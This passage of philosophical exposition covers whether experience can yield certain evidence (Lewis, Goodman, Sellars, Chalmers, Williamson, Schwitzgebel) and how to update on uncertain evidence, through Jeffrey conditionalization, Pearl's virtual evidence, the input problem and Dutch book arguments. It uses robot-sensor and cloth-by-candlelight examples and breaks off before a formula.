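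The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives an example of such a revision. Someone looks at a ripe apple and judges that there is a blue spot in the middle of her visual field. A few seconds later, in the same light, she judges that the spot is red. She knows the apple cannot have changed colour, so she may decide her earlier judgement was wrong. If she can do that, the earlier judgement was open to correction.

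Lewis could answer that she is now relying on memory, which he never claimed was certain. He could also say, as he did in the symposium, that reports of present experience need not be consistent with one another in the way that scientific claims must. Someone who sees blue where she expected red may just have had a surprising experience. That seems right about the experience, but she also classified it as blue, and she would give the same report whether the experience was surprising or she had misclassified it.

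Lewis also accused Goodman of confusing the grounds for a belief with its later confirmation. A lucky guess may be confirmed tomorrow, but that gives nobody a reason to believe it today. Gift thinks this objection fails because Goodman was explaining in the symposium what makes a report of experience *true*, and dealt with what makes a belief credible in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. In the symposium, Goodman proposed that "there is now a red patch", said at noon, is true if an earlier forecast of a red patch at noon was a genuine signal. Gift's reading defends Goodman from the charge of confusion, but it remains to be explained why a report should start at 0.95 rather than 0.5.

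### Neurath's records and Schlick's moments

Twenty years earlier, the same issue had divided the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to give knowledge a scientific basis. They called basic reports of observation "protocol sentences" and disagreed about whether a scientist could ever reject one.

In a 1932 paper, Otto Neurath argued that a protocol sentence should be an ordinary statement about a named person at a stated time, for instance that Otto perceived a table in the room at 3:15. Otto might have been hallucinating or lying, or someone might have copied the time wrongly. If his report conflicts with everything else that scientists accept, they may delete it. Neurath compared them to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dry dock.

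Moritz Schlick replied in 1934 that this disconnected science from the world. If sentences only have to agree with each other, a sufficiently consistent fairy tale is as good as a history book. He proposed that knowledge makes contact with reality in statements he called affirmations, such as "here now blue". Nobody can understand "here" and "now" in such a statement without attending to what they point at. Schlick concluded that understanding an affirmation is enough to see that it is true, much as it is with "all bachelors are unmarried".

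In return, he had to accept that an affirmation cannot be written down. Once the moment has passed, "here" and "now" no longer refer to anything, and the most anyone can record is that Schlick saw blue on a certain afternoon. That record is a protocol sentence of Neurath's kind, and it can be wrong. Schlick therefore placed affirmations at the end of a test, when a scientist looks and finds that the prediction was correct, rather than at the foundation of science.

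This restriction makes affirmations awkward inputs for a Cartesian agent. Suppose the woman conditionalizes on an affirmation as she makes it. A moment later the affirmation is gone, but she still assigns credence 1 to what is now only a record. A robot's memory contains only records. Even if Schlick's argument works, it makes certainty reasonable only for an instant, but conditionalization makes that certainty permanent.

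Neurath's view also has a difficulty, because it lets scientists delete either a theory or a report when the two conflict but gives no rule for choosing. A robot that could delete any reading that conflicted with its map would never have to revise the map. Goodman's position avoids both difficulties by giving reports some initial credibility while leaving them open to revision.

### Sellars and the myth of the given

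In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars called the whole idea of the given a myth. Philosophers usually present his objection as a dilemma about whether an experience has conceptual content, that is, whether it represents something as being of a certain kind.

If an experience has no conceptual content, it is an event like a toothache or a voltage. It can cause a belief but cannot serve as a premise for one, because it doesn't represent anything as being the case. If it does have conceptual content, for example by representing a patch as red, it can misrepresent the patch. To justify beliefs without any possibility of error, an experience would need to both have and lack conceptual content.

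Sellars also tried to explain why "it looks green" feels so much safer than "it is green". He imagined John, who works in a necktie shop that has just installed electric lighting. Under the lamps, John keeps telling customers that a blue tie is green. His colleagues correct him, and he learns to say "it looks green" instead. According to Sellars, John still feels inclined to say that the tie is green, but he has learned to hold back. He has not discovered a new kind of object that he knows better than he knows ties. "It looks green" is safer because it claims less, and John could learn to say it only after he had learned what it is for something to be green.

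According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars saw a conflict between three claims that cannot all be true: having an experience of red brings with it the knowledge that one is having it, nobody has to learn how to have such experiences, and everybody has to learn how to know that something is of a certain kind. Lewis rejected the first claim, but only because he reserved the word "know" for beliefs that could have been wrong. If he had used the word more broadly, he would probably have said that people don't need to learn how to be certain of the given. That makes his position consistent, but it also makes it difficult to see how the unlearned certainty could be a premise for "there is a box ahead", which uses concepts that people do learn.

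Klemick, in *Sellars's Core Critique of C. I. Lewis*, argues that the famous early arguments of Sellars's essay are fairly weak objections to Lewis on their own. He thinks the important objection is about meaning. Sellars denied that "red" means the quality red merely because people respond to red things by saying it. In the same way, the robot's sensor responds to both boxes and shiny floors, so its 1 means "obstacle" because the designer gave it that meaning, not because of the pattern of responses alone.

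One can avoid the dilemma by agreeing with Goodman that a premise may be fallible. An experience that represents a patch as red can then give the woman a good reason to believe that the patch is red, even though it may mislead her. But experience is not a *certain* input on this view, so a defender of certainty has to find content that cannot be mistaken.

### Judgements that contain what they are about

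A paint manufacturer could print a card with a patch of colour and, next to it, the words "the patch is this colour". The card cannot be wrong, because loading the wrong ink would change both the patch and the colour that the words ascribe to it.

David Chalmers has argued that some judgements about experience work in a similar way. When the woman attends to the reddish look of a tie and judges that her experience is like *this*, the experience is itself part of the concept she is using. If the experience had been different, her judgement would have been different too, and without it she would not have made a judgement of that kind. This is probably the best defence of certainty about experience. Every link in the chain from the box to memory failed the earlier check because the belief could stay the same while the event it described changed. That cannot happen here, because the event is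 part of the belief. The argument also offers an answer to Sellars, since the judgement has content and yet cannot be false.

Chalmers limits the claim to judgements that take their content directly from an experience the person is having and attending to. It doesn't cover "my experience is red" if "red" has its ordinary meaning, or any judgement about a moment ago.

A judgement like this is more informative than "I am in whatever state I am in", because it excludes every possibility in which the woman is having some other experience. But to learn about the corridor, she needs to know how probable *this* experience is if there is a box and how probable it is if there isn't. What she has learned about boxes concerns earlier experiences, so to apply it she has to recognize the present experience as one of the same kind. The customer with the paint card is in the same position. The card is an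 accurate sample of its own colour, but he has to compare it with a chart to find out which tin to order, and he may pick the wrong one.

Lewis acknowledged that the likeness between a present quality and past ones is not given. So the woman cannot draw any conclusion from her certain judgement until she also judges that the present quality is like past ones, and that second judgement is uncertain. If she conditionalizes on it, she runs the usual risk of becoming certain of something false.

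A defender could reply that an ideal reasoner would avoid this trouble, because it would start with a credence for every possible experience, including those it has never had, and would need no memory to interpret a new one. That may be right, but people don't have such credences, and on Chalmers's account a person normally can't form the relevant concept until the experience occurs. Wolfgang Schwarz offers another explanation of why experience seems certain, based on how an efficient learner would be built.

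### Feeling cold a millisecond at a time

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that hardly any interesting condition is luminous. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, a person is in a position to know that it does. His argument challenges the common assumption that someone who is in pain or feels cold can always know it, which is a weaker claim than infallibility.

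A woman feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She pays close attention to how cold she feels throughout the morning. If the warming takes six hours, it lasts 21.6 million milliseconds, and she cannot detect any change from one millisecond to the next. Three statements about her morning follow.

- At dawn she feels cold.
- Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
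- Whenever she knows that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.

Together these claims imply that she feels cold at noon. She feels cold at dawn, so she knows that she does, so she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step 21.6 million times takes us to noon. But she feels hot at noon, so at least one of the claims is false. Williamson rejects the claim that she always knows when she feels cold.

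He defends the last of the three statements by appeal to a margin for error. Her confidence that she feels cold fades as gradually as the feeling does. Suppose she feels cold at one moment and has just stopped feeling cold at the next. She will still be almost as confident that she feels cold, but she will be wrong. Her earlier belief was true, but it came too close to being false to be reliable enough to count as knowledge. Similarly, someone using a thermometer that is accurate to half a degree cannot establish that a room is below 10 degrees when it is 9.9.

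Williamson argues that his reasoning doesn't depend on the vagueness of "feels cold". Even if the phrase had a perfectly sharp boundary, the woman still couldn't tell which side she was on when she was close to it. The margin for error depends only on her limited powers of discrimination. The argument naturally raises the suspicion of a trick with a vague word because the same pattern of reasoning "proves" that a man with a full head of hair is bald, by removing his hairs one at a time, but that puzzle depends on "bald" having no sharp boundary.

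Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh reject the idea that knowledge always needs such a margin. In their example, someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a stranger who has just won the lottery. If the stranger had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have poisoned the water. The drinker seems to know his water is pure, although he came close to being wrong. I find the example convincing, but it may not apply to the woman's case, because her near miss is due to the ability she is relying on rather than to someone else's luck.

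Brian Weatherson and Selim Berker raise what looks like a more serious objection. Williamson assumes that the feeling and the belief about it are separate, so a person can remain confident of feeling cold after the feeling has gone. If feeling cold consists partly in believing that one feels cold, then the two must end together, and the false belief at the next moment never occurs. Judgements of the kind Chalmers describes would also escape Williamson's argument, since they contain the experience they are about. The proposal is less attractive for feeling cold itself, because a newborn baby presumably feels cold without having any beliefs about it.

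Williamson's conclusion is about knowledge, and it allows that the woman knows she feels cold at dawn. But it raises a problem for a simple policy that a defender of certain inputs might recommend, that of becoming certain of "I feel cold" exactly when one feels cold. Near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, she cannot tell whether she is following the policy.

### How reliable is introspection?

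These arguments concern what could go wrong in principle. Eric Schwitzgebel has collected evidence that introspection, the ability to observe one's own experience, often does go wrong, even outside borderline cases.

One of his examples uses a playing card. Most people, when asked, say that they see a fairly large area in front of them clearly and that it blurs only towards the edges. If such a person stares straight ahead, takes a card without looking at it, holds it out to one side and moves it slowly towards the centre, she will usually be surprised by how close it has to come before she can tell its colour, suit and value. Human vision is sharp only in a small central region, so these people have misdescribed an experience they have had all day, throughout their lives.

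Schwitzgebel has also studied reports of dreams. In a 1942 questionnaire, about 70% of American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When he gave the same question to students some sixty years later, fewer than 20% said so. He thinks it more likely that people's opinions about their dreams followed the films and television of the day than that the dreams themselves changed. If he is right, at least one of the two generations was badly wrong about its own dreams.

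Defenders of introspection can answer both cases. A dream report relies on memory, so it isn't about present experience. The card test measures what a person can identify, and she might have been wrong about that but right that the scene seemed clear to her. The best general reply is that these questions are hard, and someone who gets them wrong can still be perfect at easy ones. Nobody has found a person who attended to a severe pain and mistakenly concluded that it didn't hurt.

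Schwitzgebel accepts that some judgements about experience are easy to get right, but he adds that the same is true of perception, since it is also very hard to be wrong about whether there is a chair underneath you. So the evidence removes the reason for giving introspection a special status, though it doesn't prove that every judgement about experience is fallible. If people couldn't be wrong about their own experience, they ought to have been right about the clarity of their visual field.

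The writer Rob Bensinger makes a more mechanical argument in an online discussion of whether people can be certain that they are conscious. He says he shares the powerful impression that his own experience is infallibly present to him. But he argues that because his brain is a physical object, one part of it can represent a fact about another part only if some causal process connects them, and a stray gamma ray could disrupt any such process. The part that controls speech or hand movements can therefore never receive an infallible report.

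Someone might narrow the claim of infallibility to a single tiny part of the brain that has the experience but cannot report it. Bensinger asks how an engineer would build such a part. It would have to represent its own state in a way that no physical accident could make false, and it would have to know, with good reason, that it did so. He allows that a programmer can build an agent that never misperceives anything in a simple virtual world. That agent still shouldn't be certain of its own perception, because its code, or the software that checked the code, might contain an error.

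The judgements that Chalmers describes are the obvious candidates for an exception. A gamma ray could erase the woman's judgement that her experience is like *this*, or turn it into a different judgement, but it couldn't leave the judgement in place and make it false. Bensinger similarly concedes, in discussing Descartes, that a deceiver cannot trick a thinker into falsely believing that she is a thinker, any more than someone can pick up a box that isn't a box. These cases show that some physical states can be infallible, but that is of very little use to the rest of the brain, because whatever plans her route round the box receives the judgement through ordinary nerves.

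Another participant in the discussion trusted the usual rules of reasoning, including a rule against complete certainty, over Descartes's conviction that he existed. A critic replied that anyone who judges those rules to be sound is relying on the same fallible brain. That is true, and it also applies to Bensinger's argument, so he shouldn't be certain of his conclusion. But he doesn't need certainty, because a 95% probability that one's introspection can fail is enough to rule out credence 1 in anything that depends on its working.

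The participant who trusted the rules also described a computer program whose only instruction is to print "I exist". The output is always true, and no fault in the machine could make it false. But the program checks nothing before printing, and it would print the same words whether or not there was a box in the corridor.

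## Learning from evidence that is never certain

Conditionalization cannot use the kind of report Nelson Goodman described, which starts with a credence below 1. Richard Jeffrey published a rule that can use such reports in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey uses an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to show why we need a way to learn from uncertain evidence. A woman is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and has a credence of about 0.5 in each. When she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused the change, but she can't describe them, and she wouldn't recognize a correct description if someone else wrote it. She therefore has no proposition to conditionalize on. Jeffrey writes that "the senses are not telegraph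 lines" that deliver sentences from the outside world. He thinks people recognize faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same way, and that they can have good reasons for their new credences without being able to state them.

### What Jeffrey drops and what he keeps

Demski, in *Radical Probabilism*, breaks the standard view into five assumptions.

1. A rational agent can have different credences at different times.
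2. At any one time, its credences obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations, meaning propositions the agent learns, give it reason to change its credences.
4. Once the agent has observed a proposition, it has credence 1 in it.
5. Observing a proposition does not change any credence conditional on that proposition.

Demski calls the last of these rigidity. Suppose the robot observes that its sensor signalled. Its credence in an obstacle given a signal was 0.5, and under rigidity it stays 0.5. Since the robot now has credence 1 in the signal, its credence in an obstacle must also be 0.5, as conditionalization requires.

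Jeffrey's general philosophy, radical probabilism, requires only that credences obey the laws of probability at each time and allows them to change between times. His best-known rule also keeps rigidity but drops the requirement that observation produce certainty.

The rule applies when an experience directly changes an agent's credences in a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. Call the propositions E₁ to Eₙ and their new credences x₁ to xₙ. By the laws of probability, the agent's new credence in any other claim A must be

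new(A) = new(A | E₁) · x₁ + … + new(A | Eₙ) · xₙ

Rigidity says that each new conditional credence equals the old one, so

new(A) = old(A | E₁) · x₁ + … + old(A | Eₙ) · xₙ

This is Jeffrey conditionalization. If one of the new credences is 1, the others are 0 and the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

### The cloth by candlelight

In Jeffrey's standard example, quoted in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026), someone inspects a cloth by candlelight. It looks green to her, but she admits that it might be blue, or just possibly violet. Suppose she also wants to know whether the cloth will sell tomorrow, and has firm opinions about how well each colour sells. The credences about colour below are Jeffrey's.

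| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence that it sells, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Before she looks, her credence that the cloth will sell is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2, which is 0.38. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.53. She hasn't become certain of anything, and her credence in each colour is still above zero, so seeing the cloth in daylight could still convince her that it is violet.

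The calculation is right only if what she saw affects her credence about sales solely through the cloth's colour. If she also noticed a tear, her credence that the cloth will sell *given that it is green* should fall, and rigidity fails for this partition. She could switch to a finer partition that separates torn green cloths from undamaged ones. Jeffrey points out that in a finite case the finest partition, which lists every possibility in full detail, always satisfies rigidity. But using it would mean setting every credence directly, which he describes as starting over from scratch. The rule saves work only when an experience bears directly on a few propositions and affects the rest through them.

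Jeffrey thinks that his rule and ordinary conditionalization are each correct exactly when their conditions hold, and that neither is always correct.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, argue that Jeffrey's rule can be wrong when an experience fixes only an agent's new credences over a partition. They hold that an agent should minimize the expected inaccuracy of its credences, which they measure by squared distance from the truth. This leads to conditionalization when the agent learns something for certain, but to a different rule from Jeffrey's when it only acquires new credences over a partition.

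Suppose a restaurant's napkins usually match its tablecloths. A diner has credence 0.4 that both are green, 0.1 that only the tablecloth is, 0.1 that only the napkins are, and 0.4 that neither is. A glance at the napkins raises her credence that they are green from 0.5 to 0.6. Jeffrey's rule multiplies her credences in the two possibilities with green napkins by 1.2, giving 0.48 and 0.12. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.45 and 0.15. Before the glance, she considered a green tablecloth four times as likely as not, given green napkins. Jeffrey's rule keeps that ratio, but Leitgeb and Pettigrew's lowers it to three, though she has learned nothing about how often the napkins and tablecloths match.

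Their rule also treats near-certainty very differently from certainty. If the glance raises her credence in green napkins to 0.999, the rule gives her credence 0.65 that the tablecloth is green. If she learns for certain that the napkins are green, conditionalization gives 0.8. This gap looks like a good reason to keep rigidity when the evidence concerns only the napkins. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept that Jeffrey's rule follows once rigidity is imposed from the start, so the dispute is over whether the evidence itself can justify imposing it.

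### Why order matters

Now suppose the diner glances at the napkins and then at the tablecloth, and ends up with credence 0.6 in green each time.

| | At the start | After the napkins move to 0.6 | After the tablecloth moves to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both green | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.514 |
| Only the tablecloth | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.086 |
| Only the napkins | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.109 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.291 |

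She finishes with credence 0.6 that the tablecloth is green and about 0.623 that the napkins are. If she looks at the tablecloth first, the two figures swap. With ordinary conditionalization, learning two facts in either order gives the same result.

The results differ because the glance at the napkins already raises her credence in a green tablecloth from 0.5 to 0.56, so the glance at the tablecloth then raises it only from 0.56 to 0.6. In the reverse order, the glance at the tablecloth raises it from 0.5 to 0.6. The final credence of 0.6 depends partly on her credence before the glance, so it doesn't measure how strong the new evidence was.

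The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended giving the agent the strength of the evidence instead. His method, virtual evidence, uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The agent multiplies its odds on the claim by this ratio. It doesn't need a prior credence in the evidence or a description of it.

A ratio of 3:2 takes a credence from 0.5 to 0.6. If the glance at the napkins has this strength, the diner multiplies the possibilities with green napkins by 3 and the others by 2, then rescales so that they sum to 1. This gives the middle column of the table again. If the glance at the tablecloth is equally strong, she multiplies the possibilities with a green tablecloth by 3 and the others by 2. After rescaling, the results are 0.5625 for both green, 0.09375 for each mixed case and 0.25 for neither.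 Her credence in green is now about 0.656 for the tablecloth and for the napkins. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so it doesn't matter which she looked at first.

Whether Jeffrey's rule or Pearl's calculation is right here depends on what the 0.6 means. If the diner took everything she knew into account and settled on 0.6 for the tablecloth, then 0.6 is her credence and Pearl's calculation gives too high a number. Pearl's calculation is right if each glance alone would have moved an open-minded person from 0.5 to 0.6.

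Ratios are particularly useful for combining reports from several people. In Demski's example, the owner of an artefact wants to know whether it comes from Earth or from ancient aliens, and starts with odds of 3:1 in favour of Earth. A metallurgist reports that the test results are four times as likely if the artefact comes from Earth as if it comes from aliens. An anthropologist reports that its style is half as likely if it comes from Earth. The combined ratio is 4 × 1/2, or 2, so the final odds are 6:1. The owner doesn't need to understand either investigation, but does need to know that they are independent. If the anthropologist had read the metallurgist's results before judging the style, multiplying the two ratios might count the same evidence twice.

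### Two looks at the same cloth

Jeffrey's rule starts from new credences, and Pearl's method starts from a ratio. The question of what determines these numbers is now known as the input problem. Rudolf Carnap raised it in 1957 in letters to Jeffrey, who later published them in the collection *Induction, Probability, and Confirmation* (Maxwell and Anderson 1975). According to *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018), Carnap had considered loosening conditionalization much as Jeffrey did, but gave up because he couldn't answer this question.

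Assigning a fixed new credence to each type of experience can give wrong answers because the right credence also depends on the prior. Suppose a robot sets its credence in an obstacle to 0.5 at every signal, which is correct when its prior is 0.1. If it enters a storeroom where its credence in an obstacle is already 0.9, a signal from a working sensor would lower that credence to 0.5, when it ought to rise to 0.988.

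In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed giving each type of experience a fixed strength instead. This works like a fixed likelihood ratio, so the robot in the storeroom would get the right answer. Daniel Garber replied in 1980 that the proposal gives wrong results when an experience is repeated.

Schwarz uses the cloth example to adapt Garber's objection to Field's proposal. Suppose a look in dim light raises someone's credence that the cloth is green from 0.3 to 0.6. Her odds go from 3:7 to 3:2, so the look multiplies them by 3.5. Under Field's proposal, a second look from the same place in the same light multiplies her odds by 3.5 again, which raises her credence to 0.84, and a third raises it to about 0.95. She could therefore become almost certain of the colour just by repeating the same look. But the second look should change her credence very little, because it gives her almost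 no new information. A look from another angle might deserve more weight.

No replacement for Field's formula can work if it uses only the woman's credences about the cloth and the type of experience she has. A man could also have credence 0.6 that the cloth is green because he asked a waiter, and all his other credences about the cloth and its surroundings could match hers. If he now looks at the cloth for the first time while she looks for the second, and they have the same type of experience, his credence should rise considerably and hers should hardly move. The formula would receive the same inputs for both of them, so it must give at least one of them the wrong answer.

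The obvious difference is that she has had this experience before. If she had credences about her experiences as well as about the cloth, she could take this into account. But Schwarz argues that she would then have to recognize each type of experience infallibly, and Jeffrey wanted to do without that kind of certainty. A fallible memory of the first look would be enough in most cases, though her credence in that memory would need its own input.

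James Hawthorne's 2004 model lets the inputs depend directly on earlier experiences. This avoids the problem of the repeated look, but an agent's present credences and experience are no longer enough to determine what it should believe next. A robot could easily keep the necessary list of past readings, but the update would then treat that list as certain, much as AIXI treats its history.

Jonathan Weisberg has pointed out that a theorem of Carl Wagner's seems to make Field's proposal the only systematic answer on which the order of two experiences never matters. If so, anyone who accepts Garber's objection would have to let order matter or give up on a systematic answer.

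### The green light bulb

David Christensen and Weisberg raise a related difficulty about background beliefs. Suppose a diner has credence 0.3 that a cloth is green and, independently, credence 0.1 that the room has a green light bulb that makes any cloth look green. She looks, and her credence that the cloth is green rises to 0.6. She updates by Jeffrey's rule on the partition "green" and "not green". A waiter then tells her that the bulb is green.

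Her credence that the cloth is green should return to 0.3, because under a green bulb the cloth would have looked green whatever its colour. But it stays at 0.6. Before she looked, she had credence 0.1 that the bulb was green, whether or not the cloth was green. Rigidity keeps both conditional credences at 0.1, so the colours of the cloth and the bulb remain independent for her, and learning about the bulb can't change what she thinks about the cloth.

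The robot had the same problem when it was certain that its sensor had sent three ones and then learned that the register was stuck. Here the evidence is uncertain and the problem remains, so uncertainty doesn't solve it by itself. In both cases the agent updated on a claim about something beyond its input, and had no claim about the input itself for the bulb or the stuck register to explain.

A finer partition would help. The diner could set separate new credences for a green cloth under a green bulb, a green cloth under a white bulb, and so on. But she would need to do the same for tinted glasses, a practical joke and anything else that might later cast doubt on what she saw. Her partition would get closer to one so fine that setting credences over it would be what Jeffrey calls starting over from scratch.

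Ordinary conditionalization handles the bulb case easily if she has credences about how the cloth looks. Suppose that under a white bulb a green cloth looks green 80% of the time and a cloth of another colour does so 15% of the time. Conditionalizing on "the cloth looks green" raises her credence that it is green from 0.3 to about 0.6, and also conditionalizing on the bulb being green returns it to exactly 0.3. This is the strongest reason to want observation propositions after all. Schwarz's solution keeps propositions that play this role but doesn't require them to describe anything.

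### Jeffrey's attitude to the problem

Jeffrey never offered a formula for the inputs. In a 1968 paper he wrote that irritations of the sense organs are no more reasons for beliefs than an irritated nose is a reason for sneezing. He also thought people can't choose the credences that perception gives them. On this view, the woman who hears the recording finds herself 90% confident that she is hearing Gielgud, and she uses the rule to adjust the rest of her beliefs.

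Schwarz thinks this leaves too much out. Suppose a chemist dips a litmus strip into a solution and it turns red, the sign of an acid, but she becomes 95% confident that the solution is basic. Her response is unreasonable, yet she has followed Jeffrey's rule if she adjusts her other credences to fit. Schwarz adds that once rigidity holds, the rule follows from the laws of probability alone, so Jeffrey has added no new requirement on how people should learn. Jeffrey accepted the mathematical point and agreed that some responses to experience are better than others, but he didn't think probability theory had to supply the standards for judging them.

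Brian Skyrms showed that ordinary conditionalization can imitate Jeffrey's rule. The diner can conditionalize on the proposition that she has become 60% confident that the cloth is green. The proposition she updates on is then certain again, but this doesn't explain why the look of the cloth should have made her 60% confident rather than 90%.

Conditionalization has an input problem too, since it doesn't tell an agent which proposition to learn, but Jeffrey's rule leaves more unexplained. Once a designer has paired a signal with the proposition "the sensor signalled", the sensor model determines how far the robot's credence in an obstacle should move, and the robot can revise that model if false alarms turn out to be more common than expected. If the robot is instead just instructed to move its credence to 0.5, nothing in its beliefs explains that number or determines when it should change.

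### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book argument also supports conditionalization and seems to rule out any alternative. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together guarantee it a loss. David Lewis (no relation to C. I. Lewis) argued that anyone who plans to update in some other way is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

Suppose the robot's current credence in an obstacle given a sensor signal is 0.5, but its software will set its credence in an obstacle to 0.7 whenever the sensor signals. A bookmaker who knows this offers three bets.

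- Before the reading, he pays the robot $50 for a ticket worth $100 if there is an obstacle. If the sensor stays silent, they cancel the sale.
- Also before the reading, he sells the robot a ticket worth $10 if the sensor signals. The robot has credence 0.18 in a signal, so it pays $1.80.
- If the sensor signals, he sells the robot a ticket worth $100 if there is an obstacle. The robot's credence is now 0.7, so it pays $70.

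If the sensor doesn't signal, the robot loses the $1.80. If it does, the payouts on the two obstacle tickets cancel out and the robot loses $20 on them, but it wins $8.20 on the other ticket, for a net loss of $11.80. The robot loses money either way, which it would have avoided by planning to move to 0.5.

In Demski's account, Jeffrey replies that the bookmaker had to know in advance how the robot would update. If the robot's credence had dropped to 0.3 instead, it would have paid only $30 for the last ticket and earned $28.20 from the same bets. A bookmaker who knows more than his customer can often take the customer's money, and that doesn't make the customer irrational. The argument therefore applies only to agents who know how they themselves will update.

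The argument also assumes that the robot will learn for certain whether the sensor signalled. Demski says that without this assumption, it supports only rigidity, so an agent that knows how it will respond to uncertain evidence should use Jeffrey's rule.

This reply is more useful for human reasoners than for designers of reasoning systems. The woman listening to the recording couldn't have said beforehand how each possible sound would change her credences, but a robot that can read its own software may be able to work out exactly what it will do. Demski's fictional defender of conditionalization objects that any formula for updating is predictable, so it has to be rigid. The fictional Jeffrey answers that a theory of rational belief can contain useful advice without supplying a formula.

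### Changing one's mind without a rule

Demski calls an update "fluid" if it changes the conditional credences too, which can happen when the agent couldn't have predicted the update. For example, someone might think about a large number for an afternoon and become 95% confident that it is prime, without observing anything new. Demski is mainly interested in cases like this. Logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, is meant to describe them. A fluid update can move a credence to almost any value, but it still can't raise one from 0.

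Dutch book arguments still limit how credences can change over time. For example, an agent's present credence in a claim must equal the average credence it expects to have later. Suppose the robot has credence 0.5 that there is an obstacle but expects its credence tomorrow to average 0.6. It would sell a bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if there is an obstacle for $50. It would also pay him $60 for a contract that pays $100 multiplied by tomorrow's credence. Tomorrow, he can sell the ticket back to the robot for exactly what he owes on the contract, so he keeps $10 whatever the new credence is.

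Credences must also settle eventually. If the robot's credence swings below 0.4 and above 0.6 forever, a bookmaker can keep buying a ticket from it at $40 and selling it back at $60.

Ordinary conditionalization can break this second requirement. Demski describes an agent that is certain a coin has either a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of landing heads, when the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent has credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, and the next toss raises one of them to 2/3. With a fair coin the numbers will be equal infinitely often, so the agent's credences never converge. A defender of conditionalization can say that the agent should have considered a fair coin. Demski replies that an embedded agent can never have a full list of hypotheses, so adding the missing one after each failure isn't a general solution.

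These limits don't distinguish good thinking from damage, since a pill that scrambled someone's beliefs could produce the same credences as careful thought. Demski says a radical probabilist trusts her future beliefs only if they come from a process she regards as sound. He conceded in a later discussion that this doesn't follow from the axioms and is his own view of how to interpret them sensibly.

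### Evidence as a matter of degree

Demski has since gone further and suggested treating predictions and evidence as the same kind of thing. He uses the analogy of a prediction market, where the price of a ticket on a claim works like a credence. Normally a judge settles the bets at the end, but we can also think of the judge as a trader with unlimited money who pays the full price for every ticket on a true claim. Because no other trader can push the price back down, the judge's decision resembles an observation with credence 1.

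Other traders can act as weaker evidence. A trader might push a price up to 0.7 and no further, or have only a limited amount to spend. If the robot's sensor were such a trader, it could buy tickets on an obstacle each time it signaled one, and other traders could bid against it. A sensor that gave too many false alarms would lose money and therefore influence over the price. Evidence and prediction would then differ only in degree. Someone still has to decide how much money each trader starts with, and whether any of them deserves an unlimited supply.

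Yablo objects to rigidity for a different reason. He argues that becoming certain of a proposition can rightly change a person's credences conditional on it, because people often pick up hints about *how* it is true.

In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and an observer has bet that all three will land heads. If she reads on a sign that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads, three equally likely combinations remain for those two coins. Her credence that both landed heads is then 1/3, and her credence that all three did is 1/6, as conditionalization requires. But if she sees one of the two coins land heads and can't tell whose it is, the other still has an even chance of heads, so her credence that both landed heads is 1/2, and her credence that all three did is 1/4. In both cases she learns that at least one of the two coins landed heads, but her resulting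 credences should differ.

A Bayesian can easily reply that in the second case the observer also learned that the coin on the left landed heads, and that conditionalizing on this gives 1/4. Yablo expects this reply. He doesn't think it is definitely mistaken, but he doubts that people could describe their evidence fully enough to use it in harder cases. Suppose the observer sees a coin showing heads, a curtain closes and reopens, and she again sees a coin showing heads, which may or may not be the same one. Based on how the coins look and the time between views, she has credence 1/2 that she has seen both coins, 1/4 that she saw Al's twice and 1/4 that she saw Betty's twice.

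Yablo's rule, which he calls active conditioning, averages over what she might have been shown. There is a 1/2 chance that she saw both coins, in which case only Cleo's is in doubt and the probability of three heads is 1/2. For each of the two coins, there is a 1/4 chance that she saw that coin twice, in which case the probability of three heads is 1/4. Her new credence is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/8.

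This has the form of Jeffrey's rule, and it keeps fixed the credences conditional on what she was shown. The difference is that the partition now concerns the observation as well as the coins. That should help with cases like the green light bulb, because the diner's partition could distinguish seeing a green cloth from seeing a white cloth in green light. But the observer still needs a credence that she saw the same coin twice, and Yablo accepts that no algorithm will provide it.

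## Certainty about propositions that describe nothing

Schwarz approaches the input problem by imagining that he is designing a robot to look for mushrooms, tennis balls or landmines. A database holds the robot's credences about its surroundings, and an array of photoreceptors sends electrical signals to the database. The designer has to decide how the credences should change when a signal arrives.

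No signal is enough to determine what is in front of the robot. A small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a larger cube further away, and a red cube under white light can produce the same signal as a white cube under red light.

### Three designs

The simplest design stores a fixed list of new credences for each signal. As with the robot in the storeroom, this overwrites what the robot already knows. If the robot has learned that the lamps are probably red, it may have credence 0.9 in the white cube, and a signal that fits both cubes equally well should not change that credence.

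A better design stores a fixed sensor model, π, and combines it with the robot's old credences. For a signal S and possible states of the world E₁, E₂ and so on, the new credences are:

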